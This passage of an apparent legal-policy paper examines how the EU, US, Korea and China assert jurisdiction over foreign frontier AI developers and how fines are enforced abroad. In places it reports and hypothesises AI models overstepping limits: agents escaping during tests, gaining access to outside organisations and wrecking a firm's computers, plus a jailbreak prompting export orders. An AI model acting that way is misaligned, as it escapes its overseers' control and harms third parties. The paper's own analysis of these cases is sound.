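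The clause still has gaps. The Act distinguishes "users", who receive an AI product or service, from people affected by AI they don't use, and Article 4 refers only to the market and to users. If attackers used the Paris company's stolen weights against a hospital in Busan, the hospital would not be a user of the model, so Korea would have to argue that the attack affected the Korean market. That argument is possible, but it hardly fits the ordinary meaning of "market". The Act's duties also fall on businesses that provide AI, so a developer that keeps every model in-house may not owe them.

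For frontier models, the main duty is to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to have a way of handling safety incidents. This duty applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet criteria set by the government.

A foreign AI business without an address or place of business in Korea must also appoint a representative there if it is large enough. The implementing decree sets three alternative thresholds:

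- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) from AI services in that year;
- an average of at least a million users a day in Korea over the last three months of that year.

The representative submits the company's safety reports to the ministry, and the law treats the representative's breaches of these duties as the company's own. A developer below the thresholds must still follow the rest of the Act. The Korean government may therefore have authority over companies that have no one in Korea for it to contact.

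### Services offered into China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. They apply regardless of the provider's location, size or computing power. The measures expressly exclude companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The Paris company could therefore train and use a model of any size without coming under them.

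This resembles the EU's market trigger but is narrower, because the Chinese measures cover only services offered to the public, while the AI Act also covers a model supplied to a single business customer. A foreign developer that supplies a model to a Chinese company for internal use would fall outside the Chinese measures. If that company used the model to run a public chatbot, the measures would cover the chatbot, and its provider would have to follow the rules on content and training data. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider would also have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

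Article 20 covers services provided from abroad. If such a service breaks Chinese law, the national internet regulator notifies other bodies, which take "technical measures" against it. In practice, they block it. China does this at its own network border, so it needs no help from a foreign court or government. Blocking does not affect the model itself, which the developer can still offer everywhere else.

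| Law | What brings in a developer based abroad | Main size thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No link in the text; courts would probably require one with California | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in yearly revenue for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Somebody develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York | As in California |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Somebody develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in Illinois | As in California |
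| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | The developer operates in interstate or foreign commerce | 10²⁶ operations; for large developers, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over 36 months |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Conduct abroad affects the Korean market or users in Korea | 10²⁶ operations and further criteria for the safety duties |
| Interim Measures (China) | The developer offers a generative AI service to the mainland public | None |

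### Controls that follow the product

The United States also reaches foreign companies through export controls, which follow goods, software and technology after they leave the country. The usual controls apply to things made in America. The foreign direct product rule extends them to things made elsewhere with American technology. It has several versions, but they generally work in three steps:

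1. A company abroad makes an item directly from certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose key equipment comes from such technology.
2. The item is of a kind that the rule covers, such as an advanced AI chip.
3. The item is going to a destination or a buyer that the rule covers.

If all three conditions hold, the seller needs an American licence. A factory in Taiwan that uses American machines may need one to ship a chip to a data centre in China, even though neither the seller nor the buyer is American and the chip never passes through the United States.

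The United States used much the same theory against the Siberian pipeline in 1982 and had to back down when its allies objected. It has had more success with chip controls. The Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most important chipmaking machines, introduced their own controls in 2023 after American pressure. That is roughly how Dodge expects unilateral rules to lead to cooperation. But the cooperation also depended on the allies sharing some of the American concern about China, as they had not with Soviet gas.

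The Commerce Department briefly applied this approach to AI models themselves. A rule of January 2025 controlled the export of weights for the most capable closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and extended to some weights that companies produced abroad on controlled chips. A model trained in Paris by French engineers could have needed an American licence to go to certain countries because of the chips used to train it. In May 2025 the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Almost every frontier developer uses chips with American technology in them, so jurisdiction based on chips would give the United States some authority over nearly all frontier models, whatever their effects and wherever their customers were.

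Goods are hard to track once resold. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, helped provide restricted chips to China. In November 2026, members of both parties in Congress pushed for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill.

A government can trace access to a hosted model much more easily, because the developer can switch it off. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five senators described the order in a letter that August (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

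The order restricted access by nationality rather than location, so it covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic, while an American in Paris could in principle have kept access. Export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in America as an export to that person's country. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company had to disable both models for everyone. They became available again on 1 July.

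The jurisdictional basis for this order was about as strong as one can be, because the Commerce Department was addressing an American company in the United States. But its effects abroad were larger than those of most rules that lawyers call extraterritorial. A hospital in Lyon that had built a service on either model would have lost it overnight, though it had broken no French or American law and had no say in the decision. Applying Section 403 would have meant considering what interest France had in keeping the hospital's service running, but nothing in the senators' account of the order suggests that anyone did so.

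The senators objected mainly to the lack of a predictable process. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports their warning that companies and governments may turn to Chinese or other foreign models if they think Washington can cut off American ones without explanation. A customer who switches to a model with downloadable weights is also harder to cut off, because the developer can't turn off a copy stored on the customer's own machines.

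## Making a foreign provider comply

The American order against Anthropic's models worked at once because the company and its staff were in the United States. The European Commission cannot enforce the AI Act in San Francisco without American consent. It has to rely on what the Californian developer has in Europe, such as customers, an office or money owed to it, and on the developer's wish to keep them.

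A company with nothing in Europe can therefore break the Act at little immediate risk. But an unpaid fine could put off European customers and investors, and the Commission could try to collect it if the company later opened an office in Dublin.

### From a letter to a fine

Article 54 of the Act requires a provider based outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

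The representative gives the Commission a contact address and documentation in Europe, but few assets to seize, because the Commission fines the model provider, not the representative. A company that ignores the rest of the Act can also ignore the duty to appoint a representative. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses, €525,000 for failing to appoint a similar representative, and then had to collect the money from a company with no office in the Union.

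The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these technical dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. The mildest formal power is a request for information, which must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Businesses that build on a model may also complain to the AI Office about its provider, and Mondaq expects these complaints to become an important source of cases. Complaints could be especially useful against foreign providers, because a European customer may hold documents that the AI Office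 cannot otherwise get.

The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the provider's answers are inadequate or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through a programming interface or ask for the source code, so its staff can do much of the work from Brussels. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure environments for such tests.

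The American government can obstruct this tool even if the developer wants to cooperate. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. A developer that must give the AI Office access under European law and must refuse it under American law faces a true conflict, and the AI Act has no rule on which law prevails.

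The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The provider may offer commitments instead. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares these commitments to the remedies companies offer in EU competition cases to avoid a formal finding against them. Like the American order, withdrawal works best against a hosted model. It works badly against downloadable weights and has no effect on a model the developer never released.

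If the company refuses to withdraw a product, the Commission may be able to act through online platforms. The Act's new ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta that day what they were doing about such apps. The Commission made the request under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The makers of these apps may be hard to find, but Apple, Google and Meta have offices and large revenues in Europe.

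The maximum fine for a model provider is 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Lawfare puts the maximum above €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act also applies the 3 percent maximum to providers that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model, although Lawfare gives a lower maximum for these of 1 percent or €7.5 million.

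The EU treaties make Commission fines enforceable through member states' courts, so Irish bailiffs could seize a developer's Irish bank account if it belonged to the company the Commission had fined. Basing the fine on worldwide turnover makes it larger but does not give the Commission access to assets outside the EU.

### The first four months

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, but sources disagree about when it first used them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the first requests had gone out that week, which is consistent with 24 August and rules out 29 August.

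The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to a spokesperson cited in Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. His quote in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* shows that this figure covered both subjects of the requests, although Euractiv and Mondaq apply it to the questions about copyright and training data alone. In October, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

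The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

OpenAI soon faced further questions about the Hugging Face incident, as did Anthropic, which had disclosed that its own models gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The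 EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

In early December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to treat the incidents as possible failures of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption.

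The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, reads the Act more broadly. According to The New Indian Express, he said it can apply to any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. That is close to an effects test, which the Act does not contain for models. The Commission may not need this argument against the two companies, since both already sell models in Europe, but it would need a similar one against a developer that had only tested its model in its home country.

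The two American companies have so far answered the AI Office, which is some evidence that a foreign provider with European customers will cooperate at this stage. But answering a letter takes little effort, and the Commission has not yet ordered either company to do anything expensive.

Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press in July that it had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The New Indian Express later put the total at around 125. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. According to an open letter described by Uuk, the EU also needs its own means of checking information such as computing use and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what providers report about themselves.

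### Clearview and DeepSeek

Data protection authorities have been trying for longer to enforce European law against companies abroad. Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a search engine that uses them to identify people. Its customers are mainly police forces and other government agencies.

| Authority | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
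| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | about £7.5 million |

The four EU countries' fines total €95.7 million. When the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in October 2025, none of the authorities had reported collecting any of the money. Clearview said it had no customers or place of business in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

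The authorities have had more success with people and organisations in their own countries. Sweden fined its police in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority warned that any Dutch organisation using it would be breaking the law. The Dutch authority also looked into holding Clearview's directors personally liable, and noyb's complaint has a similar aim. Directors sometimes travel to Europe even if their company has nothing there.

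Clearview paid more in the United States, where it is based. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement of claims that relied heavily on an Illinois biometric data law. The settlement gave the people affected 23 percent of the company, a stake then valued at about $52 million. The Illinois law was not stricter than Europe's in every respect, but the plaintiffs could sue where Clearview had its assets.

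Clearview did contest the British fine, and a tribunal cancelled it in 2023. It accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in Britain, but held that data protection law did not cover services to foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. It held that a private company does not escape the law merely because its customers are foreign governments. It also read "monitoring" to include automatically collecting and sorting data for someone else to use later. It sent the case back for a decision on the rest of Clearview's appeal.

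The ruling strengthened the British regulator's claim to jurisdiction but did not make the fine any easier to collect. The ruling's interpretation of the law could still help the regulator against a company with assets in Britain.

Italy's action against the Chinese developer DeepSeek relied on the company's access to the Italian market. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

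The order had some effect on distribution but little on the model. Italians could still download DeepSeek's published weights and run them on their own machines. Doing so sends no data to China, which solves the privacy problem. But an order of this kind would achieve nothing if the authority were worried about the model helping someone build a weapon.

DeepSeek was more cooperative with another Italian regulator, the competition and consumer authority. The authority opened a case in June 2025 over inadequate warnings that the chatbot can invent facts, and closed it around the end of the year after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. Adding a warning is much easier than changing how a company handles data, so this is weak evidence that DeepSeek had accepted European regulation in general.

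### Suing a foreign developer and collecting the money

American authorities would face similar problems with the Paris company. A court first needs power over the defendant. The US Constitution guarantees due process, which courts have long taken to mean that a defendant must have minimum contacts with the place where it is sued.

In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court relaxed this requirement for federal law. American victims of attacks in Israel and the West Bank had sued the PLO and the Palestinian Authority. Lower courts had dismissed such suits because the attacks had too little connection with the United States. Congress responded in 2019 with a statute that treats the two organisations as consenting to jurisdiction if they make certain payments connected with attacks on Americans or conduct certain activities in the United States.

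The Court upheld the statute unanimously. Chief Justice Roberts explained that the strict limits on state courts exist partly to protect the American states from one another. That concern does not apply to the federal government, which also has authority over foreign affairs, so the limits on federal courts are looser, though the Court did not decide by how much. It stressed that the statute was narrow, that it concerned attacks on Americans and that the political branches had agreed on it.

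Congress could probably use *Fuld* to bring some foreign AI developers before federal courts, for example by passing a law that treats selling access to Americans as consent to suit. A developer that has never dealt with the United States would be a harder case. The ruling helps California less, because the stricter limits still apply to state courts. If California sued the Paris company in its own courts under SB 53, it would have to show that the company had sufficient contacts with the state.

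Winning the case would not produce the money if the company kept its assets in France. Courts often enforce foreign judgments that compensate a private person, but they generally refuse to enforce foreign fines. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Most American states have statutes on recognising foreign money judgments, but these exclude fines and other penalties. A Commission fine is also harder to enforce because it is an administrative decision, not a judgment.

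Public authorities enforce frontier AI rules mainly through fines, which are harder to collect abroad than private damages. A hospital that won damages from a foreign developer might be able to collect them abroad, but a regulator that fined the same developer for the same failure probably could not. States could agree by treaty to enforce each other's AI penalties, as some do for taxes, but they have not.

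### Blocking statutes and tariffs

A foreign government can also forbid its companies to comply. Britain did this in *Laker* under its Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, a response to American competition suits, including a long dispute over an international uranium cartel. The Act also bars British courts from enforcing judgments for multiple damages. A British defendant that has paid triple damages in America can sue in Britain to recover the amount above the plaintiff's actual loss.

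In 1980 France made it a crime to supply commercial information for use in foreign proceedings, except through the channels that treaties provide. The law had less effect than its drafters hoped, because the US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* that American judges could order French companies to hand over evidence anyway, and French prosecutors rarely brought charges. In the best-known case, a lawyer was fined €10,000 in 2007. French companies therefore risked more by disobeying an American judge than by breaking the French law.

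Congress could pass a similar statute against the AI Act. A Senate bill introduced in 2025 would have forbidden certain American companies from complying with the EU's rules on environmental and human rights checks in supply chains. A law like this for AI would force a developer to choose between American penalties and the European market. Some developers might welcome it, since they could tell the AI Office that American law prevented them from complying.

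The Trump administration has so far relied mainly on threats against the EU itself. A February 2025 presidential memorandum proposed tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines on American companies. That August, Trump threatened further tariffs and limits on exports of American chips against countries that regulate American technology. In December, after the EU had fined the social network X €120 million, the US Trade Representative named European companies that might face restrictions, including the AI developer Mistral. The State Department also barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted the EU's digital laws.

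These threats did not stop the fines. In July 2026 the Commission announced a €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act. Tech Policy Press reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". It is harder to tell whether the threats have made the Commission more cautious about AI. The EU postponed its high-risk rules that same month, but the amending regulation gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would be a better test, because both companies are American and the cases could lead to the first large fines under the AI Act.

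### Complying without being forced

Foreign companies often follow EU rules even where the EU could not easily force them to. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It depends on five conditions: a large market, the capacity to regulate it, strict rules, customers who will not move elsewhere to avoid those rules, and products or practices that a company cannot cheaply divide between markets. A company that meets the strictest standard for Europe may then find it easiest to follow that standard everywhere.

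The last condition fits the frontier duties well, because a developer does most of the work they require once for all markets. But a developer can still release a model in some markets and not others, as Meta did when it withheld some Llama models from European companies. The same rule can therefore lead one developer to take more care everywhere and another to keep a model out of Europe.

Several developers did more than the Commission could then require. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary Code of Practice, although Meta refused and Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them publicly. The Commission was then only days or weeks from gaining its enforcement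 powers, so the two companies may have acted partly to make a good impression on it.

Developers have a weaker record on training data. The duty to publish a summary of it began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone. Euractiv reports that many developers published only sketchy summaries or none during that year, and that about twenty received formal requests as a result. Some may have had a valid excuse, because models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Still, developers seem to have been more willing to cooperate on safety, which they would have had to work on anyway, than to disclose information that rivals and copyright owners could use against them.

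The Act may affect smaller companies mainly through their customers. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, examine its effect on banks, financial technology firms and other businesses in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They distinguish companies that the Act covers directly from those that face its requirements through a contract, as a practical condition of keeping European business, or through pressure from their own regulators and investors. A firm in Lagos that sells credit scores to a European lender might have to accept audits, report incidents and promise compensation if something goes wrong. The lender could enforce those promises as a private contract, so the rule against collecting foreign fines would not apply.

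The study compares the same business scenarios across the four countries, using laws, official guidance, company disclosures and earlier research. It finds that existing rules on data protection, finance and cybersecurity give companies a useful start, but do not determine whether the AI Act applies to a company or what role the company has under it. A company may also be unable to get the documents it needs from the vendor that built its system.

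Okoro and Radeljić chose the countries for their differences and do not claim they represent Africa. Their study was desk-based, so it identifies ways the Act could affect these businesses but does not measure how many have changed anything. It also treats the main high-risk requirements as applicable from August 2026, although the July amendments had already postponed them. The firm in Lagos therefore has more time than the study suggests, unless its European customer requires compliance sooner by contract.

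## Balancing or fixed triggers for frontier AI

Whether EU law should bind a foreign developer is a separate question from whether the EU can collect a fine from it. The effects test, section 403 and the AI Act sometimes lead to different answers to the first question, as four cases with the EU as regulator show. The effects test and section 403 are American, but section 403 is written for all states, and the EU already applies an effects test to cartels and mergers. Section 403 only limits a law's reach, so it can't extend the law to a company that the legislature left out.

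### Four developers

An American company that sells access to its model in France meets the AI Act's market trigger with its first sale, and if the model is among the most capable, the frontier duties follow. An effects test is harder to satisfy at that stage, because the model has not yet harmed anyone. If the test counted probable effects, as European competition law does, the Commission would have to show how likely the model was to cause serious harm in Europe, and a company with one subscriber might have a good defence. Section 403 would support the EU, since the company sought out European customers and the duties protect people there. California's interest in regulating the same company would count against the EU, but Californian and European duties are mostly compatible. The balance could shift for a single duty if American law forbade what European law required, as may have happened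 when American export orders delayed the AI Office's tests of Mythos.

Suppose an American company with no European business is testing an unreleased model, and the model escapes and wrecks the computers of an engineering firm in Lyon. The frontier duties do not apply, because nobody placed the model on the Union market. An effects test fits much better, because the firm can measure its losses and no thief or outside attacker came between the company's test and the harm. Hand's requirement of intent would excuse the company, but the 1982 wording might not. Under section 403, the answer might depend on the duty. The EU would have a strong claim to make the company report the incident, and France would have a strong claim to make it compensate the firm. Neither would have much claim to supervise the company's later experiments, because the laboratory and its staff are in the United States and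 California already regulates internal use.

The third developer is Chinese and publishes the weights of a capable model, which people in Europe download. In the Commission's view, uploading a model for download in the Union places it on the market there. The Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, but as Yew and colleagues note, the provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and the exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk. An effects test would not depend on where the download took place, since someone in a third country could use the same file to attack a European hospital. That effect might still be too indirect, because it depends on the attacker's own choice. Section 403 would also require some attention to China's interest in leaving its developers free to publish, even though Chinese law does not order them to. That interest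 would probably count for little if the model could help someone make a pathogen, and for more if the model were an ordinary one.

In the final case, a Californian developer blocks European users, but an engineering firm in Montreal uses the developer's chatbot to write software for a bank in Madrid. The output trigger covers the Montreal firm as a deployer. Its literal wording also covers the developer as provider of the chatbot, although Recital 22 supports the opposite reading. The frontier duties do not apply on either reading, because the output trigger does not extend to models. Yew and colleagues add that if a person or a conventional program outside the Union reworks the output first, it is arguable whether what arrives is still the output of an AI system. An effects test would depend only on what the software did to the bank. Section 403 would weigh against regulating the developer,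 which has no ties to Europe and took steps to avoid them, and would make the Montreal firm the more natural target.

| Developer | Effects test | Section 403 | AI Act's frontier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, sells access in the EU | Met if the test counts probable effects and they are large enough | Supports the EU, except perhaps where American law forbids compliance | Apply from the first sale, if the model is capable enough |
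| American, unreleased model harms a firm in Lyon | Probably met, but only after the harm | Supports reporting and compensation more than supervision | Do not apply without a link to the Union market |
| Chinese, open weights downloaded in Europe | Depends on whether an attacker's choice makes the effect indirect | Depends on how dangerous the model is | Apply, if the model is capable enough |
| Californian, blocks Europeans, output arrives through a customer | Depends on what the output does | Favours the developer | Do not apply |

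The frontier duties thus apply to a company with one customer in Lille, but not to the company whose model wrecked a firm in Lyon. An effects test would cover the second company, but would leave out the first until its model caused some harm. Neither result is absurd, since the duties are meant to prevent harm and a regulator needs some way to identify companies beforehand. But a legislature that relied on either test alone would leave out developers it had good reason to worry about.

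### An illustrative calculation

A simple model with invented figures shows why it matters who decides. Suppose that a safeguard, such as stronger protection of an AI model's weights, costs the developer's home state 30 and other states nothing. The safeguard reduces the risk of a disaster. The harm it prevents is an expected value, so removing a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 50,000 counts as 50. One fifth of the harm would fall in the home state.

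| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the home state | 30 | 30 |
| Harm prevented at home | 10 | 2 |
| Harm prevented abroad | 40 | 8 |
| Net result for the home state | −20 | −28 |
| Net result for other states | +40 | +8 |
| Net result for everyone | +20 | −20 |

With the larger risk, the home state declines to require the safeguard because it would pay 30 to save 10. If other states defer to it, the world loses the 20 that the safeguard would have gained. With the smaller risk, the home state is right to decline, but the affected states will impose the safeguard if they can, because they gain 8 and pay nothing. The world is then 20 worse off.

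Both mistakes happen because the state that decides does not bear all the consequences. If the affected states had to pay a share of the cost equal to their share of the benefit, here 80 percent, the safeguard would cost them 24. They would impose it when it would save 40 but not when it would save 8, which is the right decision in both cases. A market trigger has a similar but weaker effect. When the EU makes a model more expensive to supply, European customers may pay higher prices or lose access to the model, so the EU bears part of the cost. It would bear almost none of the cost of regulating a company that sells nothing in Europe.

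A perfectly informed judge applying section 403 could also get both answers right, by insisting on the safeguard in the first case and deferring in the second. But the two columns might describe the same model. If the chance of disaster is one in 5,000 instead of one in 1,000, the expected harm falls from 50 to 10. Two competent regulators could easily disagree by a factor of five about an event that has never happened. A judge would have no reliable way to choose between them, so the result of balancing would depend largely on whose risk estimate the judge believed.

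### What economists make of choice of law

*Choice of Law* (Guzman 2002) describes the same two failures in a more general form. If every affected country can apply its law abroad, any country that loses from an activity can block it, so the world gets too much regulation. The world gets too little if no country can apply its law abroad, because each government can then restrain only its own companies. Doing so lowers their profits without protecting its people from foreign companies that do the same thing. California would be in this position if it stopped its developers from releasing a dangerous kind of model while developers elsewhere continued.

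Guzman cites European competition law as evidence. Before the common market, European countries had uniformly permissive competition laws and did not apply them abroad. The law became much stricter once authority passed to the European level. This history fits the theory, although the founders of the common market had other reasons to want strict competition rules.

Companies subject to overlapping laws also have to meet their combined requirements. Guzman gives the example of a company selling securities in three countries, one with the strictest rules on disclosure, another on fraud and the third on insider dealing. The company has to follow the strictest rules on all three subjects, a combination that none of the legislatures chose. A frontier developer might similarly need European security measures, an independent audit in Illinois and a representative in Seoul.

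Guzman therefore objects to Justice Souter's finding in *Hartford Fire* that there was no conflict because British law only permitted what American law prohibited. Governments rarely pass statutes to permit an activity, so a court should presume that a country with no law on an activity wants to permit it, unless the evidence shows that the country is indifferent. This is sensible for reinsurance in London, which Parliament had deliberately left partly to self-regulation. It is less convincing for frontier AI in the United States. Congress has several bills before it but has not agreed to pass any, so the lack of a statute does not mean it has decided that developers should be free from testing.

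One of Guzman's remedies is to let foreign victims sue on the same terms as local ones. If damages cover all the harm to outsiders, wherever they live, companies go ahead only when the total benefit exceeds the total cost. In the model above, a developer liable for all expected harm would pay 30 for the safeguard to avoid 50 in damages, but not to avoid 10, and nobody would need to decide which state's regulator should prevail.

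However, a developer cannot pay more than it has. If the one-in-a-thousand disaster would cost 50,000 and the company is worth 10,000, its expected liability is 10 instead of 50, so it does not buy the safeguard. Liability works reasonably well for the damaged firm in Lyon, but badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company many times over, which is the kind of harm frontier AI rules mainly address.

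*Two Economists, Three Opinions?* (Michaels 2006) finds that the economic answer to such questions depends on the model. Michaels asks which country's liability law should apply when someone acts in one country and injures people in another. If only the injurer can prevent the harm, the law of the place of injury does better than the law of the place of conduct whenever some of the injury falls abroad. This result supports regulation by the affected states, but it assumes that they can only award compensation and cannot prohibit the conduct or add punitive damages. Frontier AI rules order precautions and can keep a model off the market, so the result does not carry over to them, and the smaller-risk column shows why. The analysis also changes if victims can protect themselves, since a hospital, for example, has less reason to update its computers if it expects full compensation whatever it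 does.

Michaels also questions adding up gains and losses across countries. A national government can use taxes to compensate people who lose from an efficient rule, but there is no world government to compensate countries that lose. The 20 gained in the first column does not help the home state, which is 20 worse off. Governments may also care about things other than wealth, such as keeping a strategic industry or letting voters decide, and economists, like the judges who applied section 403, have no common scale for comparing these aims.

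Other critics doubt that governments pursue their people's welfare. Erin O'Hara and Paul Stephan, two law professors, argued in response to Guzman that interest groups shape both national laws and international agreements. Guzman (2002) accepts this in *Public Choice and International Regulatory Competition* but thinks most of the analysis still holds. One of the original article's examples shows how interest groups can change the outcome. Two countries each have companies that gain 10 from an activity and residents who lose 15. Both should stop it, but if each government gives its companies' interests double weight, it compares 20 with 15 and lets the activity continue. Governments that compete to attract AI developers might do the same, so giving every affected state the right to regulate does not guarantee that any of them will.

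### The case for fixed triggers

A developer makes some of its most important decisions, such as what to train a model on, before it has anything to sell. With fixed triggers, its lawyers can tell it before training which laws will apply if it sells in France. Under section 403, they could only guess how a judge would later weigh eight factors. Predictability matters most in one of the models that Michaels examines. Even if a predictable rule sometimes selects the worse law, the loss may be smaller than what people save by knowing in advance what they have to do.

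The AI Act gives companies less notice than this suggests. A developer may not know that a customer's customer will sell an app in Germany, and the Commission's test for internal models is open to dispute. The Commission can reduce these doubts by publishing clearer examples, but clearer drafting would do much less to help a company predict how a court will weigh French interests against American ones.

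Fixed triggers are also faster. The dispute in *Timberlane* over who should regulate a Honduran sawmill went on for about eight years after the Ninth Circuit revived the case, whereas the Commission sent its first requests to AI developers within about a month of gaining the power to do so. Speed matters because a frontier model can become obsolete much less than eight years after its release.

Supporters of balancing could answer that a regulator may act first and weigh the competing interests later. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026), in *Extraterritorial Lawmaking*, propose something similar for competition law. States with overlapping authority would have to consult and negotiate in good faith, but could take temporary and reversible measures if the talks stalled. That would work for suspending access to a hosted model, but not for a decision about releasing weights, because nobody can recall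 the copies.

The remaining argument for the market trigger is that it treats developers from California, Hangzhou and Paris alike. Under a balancing test, a company's duties would depend partly on how strongly its government objected to them, so two companies selling equally dangerous models in France might face different rules. Governments would also have a reason to exaggerate their objections. The market trigger still leaves burdens unequal, because a Californian developer has to satisfy both SB 53 and the AI Act, while a developer from a country with no frontier rules has to satisfy only the AI Act. The duplication is a fair complaint, but the EU could address it by giving credit for work done under comparable laws, without weighing interests case by case.

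### The case for balancing

The usual argument for balancing is that it spares companies from contradictory orders. For frontier AI, true conflicts seem to be rare, because a developer can test a model to the stricter of two standards, publish one framework and report an incident to two authorities. The serious conflicts involve secrecy and access, as with Mythos, and a legislature can handle those with a short clause like the one Congress wrote for Americans working abroad. Guzman's point about accumulated burdens is harder to dismiss, because even compatible duties can add up to a burden that outweighs their benefits.

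Balancing in court is also a crude way to reconcile policies. Criddle and Fox-Decent illustrate this with the uranium cartel of the 1970s. Producers in Australia, Canada, France, South Africa and Britain had fixed prices with their governments' support. Those governments complained that the United States had depressed the price by barring foreign uranium from American reactors. The American court could apply the Sherman Act or decline to, but it could not write a compromise on uranium prices. It entered a default judgment against the cartel's members, and the appeals court upheld the judgment after considering the foreign interests.

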